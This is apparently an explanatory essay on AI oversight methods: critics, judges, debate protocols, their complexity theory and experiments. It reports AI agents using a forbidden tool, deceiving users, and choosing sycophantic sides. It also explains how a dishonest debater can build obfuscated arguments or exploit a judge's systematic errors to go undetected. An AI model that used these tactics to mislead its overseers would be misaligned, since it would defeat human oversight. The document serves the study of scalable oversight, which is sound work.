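In one test, the agents answered questions by searching, and could also use a forbidden tool that returned the correct answers. After ordinary training for success, an agent built on Qwen3-8B used the tool almost every time. After training against a learning critic, it stopped using the tool. In another test, agents played professionals who had made a mistake or were pursuing a hidden aim, and a user asked them about it. Agents trained against a learning critic deceived the user in 6 to 9% of cases,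 depending on the model. Agents trained against a fixed critic, which did not learn, did so in 22 to 97% of cases. Li and colleagues explain that an agent facing a fixed critic tries different wordings until one gets past it, and training then reinforces that wording.

The judge's most effective protection against invented accusations was a simple automated check that the behaviour and evidence cited by the critic were in the record. The check ran before the judge considered the critic's reasoning. Without it, the judge approved about half of the bad accusations, and the agents kept using the forbidden tool. With the full method, including the check, the judge approved 1.9% of the bad accusations and wrongly rejected 8.8% of the good ones.

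Li and colleagues also prove that the judge can make some errors without ruining the critic's incentives. When an agent is honest, the correct report scores 0 and a false accusation scores $-c$, a difference of $c$. If the judge's average score for each report is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference is still at least $c - 2\varepsilon$. The correct report therefore keeps its advantage as long as

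$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{2}.$$

The measured error rates, which are averages over a sample, appear to meet this condition, but the proof requires it to hold for every possible record and accusation. A critic could still benefit from a rare kind of false accusation that the judge nearly always believes.

Since the judge was an AI model, these experiments provide no evidence about how well people would handle the accusations. The method also works better on some kinds of deception than others. If an agent claims to have searched the web when it used a forbidden tool, the record shows that the claim is false. An argument made of carefully selected true statements is harder to expose, because checking a quotation can confirm that the words are in the record but not that they mislead. The critic would have to cite the evidence the argument left out, which may not be in the record.

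### What false alarms do to a warning

A critic that is usually right about individual arguments can still issue mostly false warnings if manipulation is rare. In an invented example, an AI produces 1,000 arguments, 100 of which are manipulative. A critic flags 80 of the manipulative arguments and 135 (15%) of the 900 honest ones. Only 80 of its 215 flags, or 37%, are right.

Now a judge looks at each flag. Suppose that the judge upholds 75% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. That leaves 60 true flags and about 40 false ones, so about 60% of the upheld flags are right. In terms of odds, manipulative arguments start at 1 to 9, and each stage multiplies the odds by how much more often it picks out a manipulative argument than an honest one:

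$$\frac{100}{900} \times \frac{0.80}{0.15} \times \frac{0.75}{0.30} \approx 1.48,$$

which again is about 60%.

The judge makes the warnings more reliable, but 40 manipulative arguments still get through. The critic missed 20 of them, and the judge dismissed the critic's flags on the other 20. About 40 honest arguments are also wrongly counted as manipulative. If training penalises the AI for these, it learns to avoid honest arguments that happen to attract accusations.

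The share of upheld flags that are right would rise more if the judge got better at rejecting false flags than at accepting true ones. If the judge upheld every true flag but still accepted 30% of the false ones, 66% of the upheld flags would be right. If the judge still upheld 75% of the true flags but accepted only 10% of the false ones, 82% would be right. The share falls when manipulation is rarer. With only 10 manipulative arguments in 1,000 and the original error rates, about 12% of the upheld flags would be right.

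Karnofsky proposed using critics with different tendencies. Some would receive an especially large penalty for a false alarm, and others for missing a problem that someone finds in another way. The effect of these penalties is easy to calculate. If a critic thinks that an argument is manipulative with probability $p$, a false alarm costs it $F$ and a miss costs it $M$, then flagging the argument has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and staying silent has an expected cost of $pM$. The critic does better by flagging when

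$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the critic should be cautious and flag a problem only when it is more than 90% sure there is one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the critic should flag a problem whenever it is more than 10% sure, which makes it prone to false alarms.

The table below adds one critic of each kind to the invented example, along with a more careful judge who upholds 95% of true flags and 2% of false ones. The last two columns each give the number of manipulative arguments caught, then the number of honest arguments wrongly judged manipulative.

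| Critic | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | With the original judge | With the careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 10 | 80% | 30 and 3 | 38 and 0 |
| Original | 80 | 135 | 37% | 60 and 40 | 76 and 3 |
| Alarm-prone | 96 | 450 | 18% | 72 and 135 | 91 and 9 |

The alarm-prone critic does a lot of harm with the original judge, who upholds almost twice as many of its false flags as its true ones. With the careful judge, it becomes the most useful of the three because it misses so few manipulative arguments. The cautious critic catches fewer than half of them with either judge, but people could act on its flags even if they had no way to check them. Karnofsky makes the same point about very serious threats, where a single warning from a reliable critic might be enough reason to stop and investigate.

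He also sees a use for unreliable critics when people cannot settle the disputes they raise. A company could run many different critics and become more careful as more of them object. This works best if their mistakes are independent. Ten copies of one model that share a misconception will all raise the same false alarm, so the company learns little more from ten than from one. People can also use flags to choose which arguments to examine, without treating a flag as proof of manipulation. In the invented example, an expert who examined only the arguments flagged by the original critic would read 215 instead of 1,000 and still see 80 of the 100 manipulative ones.

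In the table, a judge upholds the same share of each critic's false flags, but the real share may be higher for the cautious critic. That critic flags an honest argument only when it closely resembles a manipulative one, and the same resemblance is likely to fool the judge. Most of the alarm-prone critic's false flags may be easy to dismiss, but a judge who has dismissed several hundred of them may stop reading the rest carefully.

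## How a debate between AIs is set up and decided

In a debate, the accused AI can respond to its critic, which it could not do in the early experiments with critics. Training rewards whichever side the judge believes at the end. The rules of the debate determine how much of the dispute the judge has to understand.

### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps.

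1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each of them states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater gains exactly what the other loses.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but they had no definition of honesty to use for scoring, and the debaters could have colluded on a consistent set of lies.

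The judge might be instructed to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The judge could also be instructed to punish a debater for misleading behaviour that the opponent has exposed, even if the original question then goes unanswered. The judge would then punish a debater that supports the correct answer with an invented quotation, if the opponent exposes it.

One model can play both sides in training, so the debaters are equally skilled. Go programs also learned by playing against themselves. A beginner who cannot tell whether a professional's move is good can still count the score at the end, and the winner of a game between two strong players probably played better. After training, developers could skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, because a model whose answers were attacked in training should choose one it can defend.

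### Alaska or Bali

The paper's main example is a person who asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, but the person cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. The other debater, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The person could never have compared every destination on Earth. Bob's opening narrows the question to a choice between two places, and Alice's reply narrows it to whether a passport will arrive in time, so the debaters never discuss the beaches or the price of the flight. After Bob's answer, the dispute depends on how quickly one office issues passports, which the person can look up.

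The debate ends when a debater resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor reason to stop, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers and equally sure of Alaska one statement later.

Suppose Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer to Hawaii. She should then lose, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural in a discussion between people, who learn from each other as they talk. But the rule keeps the debate on one line of argument, which is why it can be short.

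All the possible arguments about the holiday form a branching tree, and a debate follows one path through it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper about the human side of debate, describes another path, in which Alice objects that Bali is too hot and Bob replies that the person prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but Bob points out that it is January, and Alice loses again. A judge who saw only the passport debate could have guessed that Alice would lose this one too, because a strong debater would have raised the heat if that had been a better objection. The judge couldn't infer this if Alice were a weak debater, because she might have missed a better objection.

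This also means that a debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unintuitive. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. Winning this way also makes less sense when an argument adds up many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting one piece should hardly matter. For these arguments, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

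### Choosing a format

In the 2018 game, debaters choose their own answers, so the rules never force anyone to lie. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, which guarantees a disagreement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* assigns sides partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

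Assigning debaters an answer to defend tests whether a judge can recognise the truth, but letting them choose is closer to what happens when a model believes its own mistake. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried both with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When a lone consultant chose which answer to defend, judges were as easily convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. When a debater chose and an opponent argued the other side, judges did a bit worse than with the consultant if the choice was right, and much better if it was wrong. Training a model on the debate verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce its mistakes.

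Letting AI debaters choose their side also allows sycophancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gave models moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, along with a description of a judge who probably disagreed with them. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge rather than the one they had consistently taken before.

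The order of speaking also matters because, if debaters alternate, whoever speaks last can make a point that nobody answers. Carro and colleagues found that their AI judge significantly favoured the second speaker in such debates. Many experimenters therefore have both debaters write at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds. The debaters can also argue the question twice and swap places, though this doubles the judge's reading. Irving and colleagues suggest a handicap, like the extra points that the second player gets in Go.

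Experimenters often fix the number of rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, which the researchers kept short to hold people's attention. Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to stop and then give a probability for each answer. The number of turns made little difference to Kenton and colleagues' AI judges. Experimenters can test whether a debate is long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate has not settled anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures what the replies add by including a condition in which the judge sees only the answer and the critic's opening statement.

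Verified quotations are useful when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as a story that only they can read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters mark their quotations, and a program labels each one as verified if the same words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, or unverified if they don't. This catches invented quotations only if the debater marks them, and it cannot catch a real sentence quoted out of context.

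Some formats let the judge ask questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a few informal debates between human experts on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, even the layperson who was present picked the liar, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout. But questions can also make it too easy for the judge to catch a human liar. In a debate about a picture, a judge could give each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is hard for a human liar but might not be for an AI.

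### What a judge can settle with help

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. To apply it to debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple program, $H$, which decides whether a statement is true. The program must be reasonably fast, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

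A judge alone can settle only the questions that $H$ answers directly. These form the class P. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people can solve a hard sudoku quickly, but anyone can check a completed grid. If $x$ is what the adviser shows the judge, the answer to question $q$ is yes when

$$\exists x\; H(q,x),$$

which means that there is some $x$ the judge would accept. This is the class NP. A single adviser could show that Bali is a good destination, but could not so easily show that nowhere is better.

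An opponent makes that possible, because the opponent can name a better place if one exists. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

meaning that Alice has a statement $x$ that survives every possible objection $y$. More turns add more layers of "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

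Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, and Bob objects. Alice now has to say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the correct number, 41,538, the extra prime must be in the upper half, and Bob says so. Alice then has to divide the upper half, and so on. After at most 20 halvings, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and check that number.

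Bob, however, had to know which half was wrong each time. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would need only about 330 halvings, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly $10^{50}$ steps, more than any real debater could carry out. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

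### How much computing and checking debate needs

Debate is not much use if the honest debater can win only by performing an impossible calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that avoid this problem. If solving a problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

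In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the work. Bob names one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, Bob has no error to name. This version requires an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time.

People often disagree about individual steps. A later version of the paper (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If her opponent, Bob, challenges this estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

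The honest side wins such a debate at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes this more reliable. This holds only if small errors in the estimates have little effect on the conclusion. An average over many people's answers meets this condition, but a count of whether an odd or even number of people said yes doesn't, because one mistake reverses it.

The number of human judgements needed to settle one challenge is fixed, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published procedure, and a conclusion that does not magnify errors in the estimates, the judge would need about 20 million samples of human opinion. The proof does not require this number to be small, so a practical version might need far fewer.

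Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how little the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. If a computation consists of $s$ elementary operations, each with two inputs, then

$$\text{bits inspected} \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

Bob uses $\log_2 s$ bits to say which of the $s$ operations is wrong, and the judge reads that operation's two input bits and one output bit. For a million operations, the total is 23 bits.

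Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that an efficient debate can settle. For a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits if every bit of the input matters, and a hard problem could need more. If the judge's ordinary checking procedure would take $n^3$ operations for an input of $n$ bits, the formula gives only 63 bits for the same million-bit input. These results again assume unlimited debaters, and the paper leaves open whether they hold for limited ones.

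Checking judgement calls can also take little work if the argument does not depend too heavily on any one of them. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob checks ten of her supporting papers at random, he has only about a 6% chance of missing every false one. If Alice had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single error could have changed the result, and Bob would have had to check all 50. Under the proposed rules, Alice loses for making such a fragile argument.

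All of these theorems assume that the judge's final check is correct. Irving and colleagues say that their model treats judges as "limited but free of error". In the doubly-efficient debates, human raters' opinions define the right answer, so a prejudice that most raters share would count as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of a judge who is wrong about some questions as an open problem. Later theory, such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), deals with obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can find the faulty step, but still treats human judgement as a black box that correctly answers any question.

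The judge in these theorems also considers only what the rules call for, whereas a person reads the whole exchange, including the confident tone and the frightening anecdotes. A driver who spins the rear wheel and hears a grinding noise may still blame the gearbox because the first mechanic vividly described an accident. A manipulative argument can persuade a judge in this way without winning the disputed step.

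### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested a version of the game with a judge that made mistakes. They used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels that were not black.

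The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but they could mislead by choosing which pixels to reveal, so the experiment tested a simple kind of manipulation. OpenAI's post about the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), shows a game in which the image is a 5 and the liar argues that it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

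The table shows how often the judge chose the correct digit. In one version, the liar had to name its digit in advance, and in the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit | Debate, any wrong digit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The best-known result is the rise in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Some of that gain probably came from the judge having to compare only two digits once it knew both claims. When the judge still had to choose among all ten digits, debate improved its accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 points with four. But when the liar had to name a digit, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked, which made the test harder for the honest side.

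Speaking last helped here too. With four pixels and no named digit, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when the liar went first, but only 51.0% when the honest debater went first.

Lies worked best when the liar argued for an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect this was because debaters could not reveal black pixels. An honest debater could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a gap where an 8 would have a line. Restricting the evidence debaters may reveal can therefore make certain lies easier to defend.

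The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, they tried thousands of continuations and could query the judge while doing so. The experiment therefore approximates the best possible play against one fixed judge, but does not show that training would find it. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had more information, and they could not use language to mislead it.

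Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue in words about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel. When Alice states the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win if he knows she is wrong. If he does nothing, he in effect admits that she is right, so the possibility of a check can settle a point without anyone using it. The honest player usually won, but the researchers played only informally.

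### When honesty pays

Suppose that one debater defends the truth and the other a falsehood, and that the judge sides with the truth with probability $q$. If the winner gains one point and the loser loses one, the honest debater can expect

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q-1$$

points, and the dishonest one can expect $1-2q$. Honesty pays better when

$$2q-1 > 1-2q, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

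If $q = 0.6$, the honest debater gains 0.2 points per debate on average and the liar loses 0.2. If $q = 0.45$, the honest debater loses 0.1 points and the liar gains 0.1.

Honesty has the same expected advantage over lying, $2q-1$ points, whether the opponent is honest or lies. Suppose that when both debaters are honest, or both lie, each wins half the time and so expects 0 points. A debater facing a liar then expects $2q-1$ points from being honest and 0 from lying, while a debater facing an honest opponent expects 0 from being honest and $1-2q$ from lying.

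Training can turn this small advantage into a fixed habit. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies the odds that the debater is honest by $e^{\eta(2q-1)}$, where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. After $t$ rounds, the odds have changed by a factor of

$$e^{\eta t(2q-1)}.$$

The table shows how often a debater would be honest if it started at 50% and $\eta$ were 0.1.

| Rounds of training | Judge with $q = 0.6$ | Judge with $q = 0.45$ |
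|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 88% | 27% |
| 200 | 98% | 12% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The better judge gets two debates in five wrong, yet the debater becomes almost perfectly honest. Debate is attractive as a training method mainly because the model's answers can become much more reliable than the verdicts that trained it. With the other judge, who is only slightly worse than a coin toss, the debater ends up lying 98% of the time. Individual verdicts matter little because, over hundreds of rounds, the random errors mostly cancel out while the small bias towards one side adds up.

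*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that would help strong judges and worsen the errors of weak ones. The researchers stress that a threshold between the two is only an intuition, and that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

Several judges can vote, but voting also has a threshold, since it helps only when each judge is right more than half the time. If eleven judges err independently and each is right with probability $q = 0.6$, the majority is right 75% of the time. With $q = 0.45$, that falls to 37%.

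In practice, $q$ depends on the lie as well as the judge. A debater in training will look for the lies that work best, so even if a judge sees through most lies, $q$ may still fall below one half for the best ones. It can also change as the debaters learn. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

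The effect of a judge's mistakes also depends on whether they follow a pattern. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes systematic mistakes, which an AI can learn to predict, from unpredictable, noisy ones. If the mistakes are noisy, honesty may still be the best strategy. But suppose a judge sides with the truth 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and only 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps because of a common misconception, for an average of 60%. A debater that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart will learn to be honest on all of them, but if it can tell them apart, it will learn to lie on the fifth that the judge usually gets wrong.

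## Whether a lie is harder to defend than to expose

Debate training makes a model honest only if judges side with the truth more than half the time, even against the best lies the model can find. There is a simple argument for expecting them to. Valid steps from true premises never lead to a false conclusion, so a debater who defends a falsehood must at some point say something false or draw a conclusion that does not follow. An equally capable opponent can find that mistake and explain it simply enough that the judge will recognise it. An honest debater's case has no such mistake, and if an opponent invents one, the judge can look and see that nothing is wrong.

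Every part of this argument is open to challenge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of the 2018 game with people in place of the AIs. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges hired online. The first judges were often inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano began to screen them. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected judges who could follow an argument but could not work out the answer themselves. Debaters defending wrong answers still found several ways to avoid being caught, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to block most of them.

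### Whether a false conclusion needs a false step

A debater can mislead with true statements, as with the list of plane crashes. If the rules require attacking one of the opponent's claims, the honest debater then has no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: taken together, which answer do these claims support? The honest debater can attack the opponent's answer to that question, and so can challenge the step from several real crashes to the conclusion that a flight is dangerous.

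Uncertain claims cause a different problem. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says so, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge gives the round to whoever was closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score that measures how much the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's. With a logarithmic score, the liar gains about 0.02 points when the claim turns out true and loses about 5.3 when it turns out false, so the honest debater comes out ahead by

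$$0.02 \times 5.3 - 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.086$$

points on average.

A debater can also change what a statement means during a debate. A mechanic asking for money may call a gearbox "worn" and mean that it is about to fail. Once his opponent has drained clean oil from it, he may say he meant only that it is not new. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the AI debater, saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot choose the meaning that has become convenient. It has to settle on one meaning or give answers that contradict the original debater's, and the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. People cannot be copied, so for human debaters, one substitute Barnes and Christiano devised was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

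In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends the problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to write out. But cross-examination works by forcing a debater to reveal what it means, so it doesn't help with a mistake that the debater itself cannot locate.

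### Whether the judge can follow the refutation

Debate can narrow some disputes to a single fact that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is correct. The second objects that a library function used in the trace works differently than the first AI claims. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for another version. The judge then only has to look up which version the program uses.

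Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may sense that an approach will get messy without being able to say why. Debate is suited to knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning. For knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, Barnes and Christiano looked to other methods, in which people would test whether a model's learned habits of judgement deserve trust. They largely concede that debate is poorly suited to this second kind of knowledge, which matters for language models because they learn from enormous numbers of examples.

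*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that even when there is an argument a person could judge, it may have too many steps for an AI ever to produce, although the AI may reach the same answer through a short argument that only an AI can follow. The debaters then have to use the short argument as a guide and show the judge only a small part of the long one.

The judge also has to recognise a good refutation, and skilled persuasion might prevent that. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, done research in advance and practised for hours. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much money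 for a charity as the canvassers.

These experiments tested persuasion without an AI opponent, whereas in a debate the other side has the same skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly, which debate rules can limit. Coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length. But equal skill only stops one side from overpowering the other. If both sides argue so well that the judge has to guess, the truthful side wins half the time, and training requires it to win more often than that.

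### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, such arguments became the main obstacle for researchers trying to prove that debate works.

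Barnes and Christiano drew the dishonest arguments about physics problems as trees. In one, the false answer "It speeds up" was supposed to follow from two sub-questions, both answered "yes", and those answers rested on further sub-questions. At every early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to check every point. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

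The honest arguments were long too. The ones Barnes and Christiano had partly worked out already contained more than 20 points each. In places, the two sides disagreed only about whether something was certain or 96% likely, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. In the argument about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost one point and had to restart that part, this time covering gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

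To build an obfuscated argument, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must really support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the debater either has a true answer or has collected enough false claims to defend a false one. The method is the same in both cases and the resulting argument does not show whether the answer is true, so an obfuscated argument is manipulative in the sense of being symmetric and covert. The debater can build one without knowing that any particular statement in it is false.

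A version in formal logic makes the trick precise. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $F$ is false, the second assertion is false exactly when $A$ is true, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. The debater can defend each assertion with another pair built the same way, which gives four assertions, still with only one false. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and each has a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

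#### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 plausible steps. Her argument works only if every step is right, and exactly one is wrong. Bob, who is honest, knows from a separate experiment that the conclusion is false, but he cannot find the error. He can only tell the judge that one step is wrong and that each has about a 1% chance of being the wrong one.

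In the other case, Alice's conclusion and every step of her argument are true. Bob is now the dishonest one, and he tells the judge exactly the same thing. In both cases, Alice responds by inviting the judge to check any step.

The judge starts with no idea which case it is and checks $k$ different steps at random. A sound argument always passes, while the flawed one passes with probability $1-k/100$. If all the checked steps are correct, the probability that Alice's argument is sound is therefore

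$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - k/100)}.$$

| Steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 89 | 90.1% |

To be 90% sure, the judge has to check 89 of the 100 steps, so the debate saves almost no work. If the judge checks only one step and rules on the result, a dishonest Alice will win 99% of the time. Believing Bob whenever he claims there is an error but cannot locate it would let a dishonest Bob defeat every long argument.

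The judge's task would be easier if Alice's conclusion could survive a few mistakes. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion was false, finding ten steps correct would make the judge about 91% sure. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or would need many flaws to be wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

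#### When failing to find a flaw is evidence

Alice could break the tie by convincing the judge that Bob could find an error if there were one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that it is extremely hard to factor, although quick tests can show that it is not prime. The honest debater presents such a test, with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

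Here, the judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. A critic's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that it has none, whereas failure to find a factor would be little evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this lie would be a problem in practice, but in the physics debates they saw no comparable difference that the judge could use. An honest debater could not prove its sincerity by giving its real reasons for believing an answer, since these may depend on shortcuts that a layperson cannot check.

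How often AI debaters would argue like this is unknown. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their arguments. The tactic was less obviously useful in debates without a fixed structure, because a liar could be vague or change the subject instead. Obfuscated arguments have not appeared in later work, but Irving considers the follow-up experiments on scalable oversight too underpowered to detect them.

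### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation*. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In the earlier game, Bob loses if he cannot say which step is wrong. In the new one, he only has to estimate reasonably how likely each part is to be wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks the claim in question is to be true.
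2. Alice bets that Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what these imply for the claim above. If Bob's earlier figure was off in the direction that Alice bet on, he pays her in proportion to the gap. If it was off in the other direction, she pays him.
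5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the verdict settles the last bet.

In each round, Alice's average payoff is

$$w\,a\,(v-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is Bob's earlier probability, and $v$ is the one that his new estimates imply or, in the last round, the person's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The bet $a$ is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and $0$ for "about right". The weight $w$ grows from round to round. Alice also receives a small payment at the start if Bob's opening probability favours her answer.

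Consider the 100-step argument with one hidden error, and suppose that Alice divides it into ten groups of ten. Bob gives the conclusion no chance of being true and each group a 90% chance of being sound. When Alice picks a group, he gives each step in it a 99% chance. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison between rounds. For the last bet, she says that 99% was too low. She is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but the remaining time she loses 0.99. Leaving aside the weight, her average is

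$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

Bob never found the error, but Alice gained nothing from the obfuscation. She would do better if she knew where the error was and could avoid it. But then a Bob with somewhat more computing power could find the error too, and adjust his probabilities.

#### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose that all 100 steps are right, but a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities. Alice picks any step, the person confirms it, and she gains 0.01. Bob's lie about the conclusion is large, but his penalty is tiny because he spread his doubt across all 100 steps.

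The protocol prevents this by requiring Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, however those errors are arranged,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

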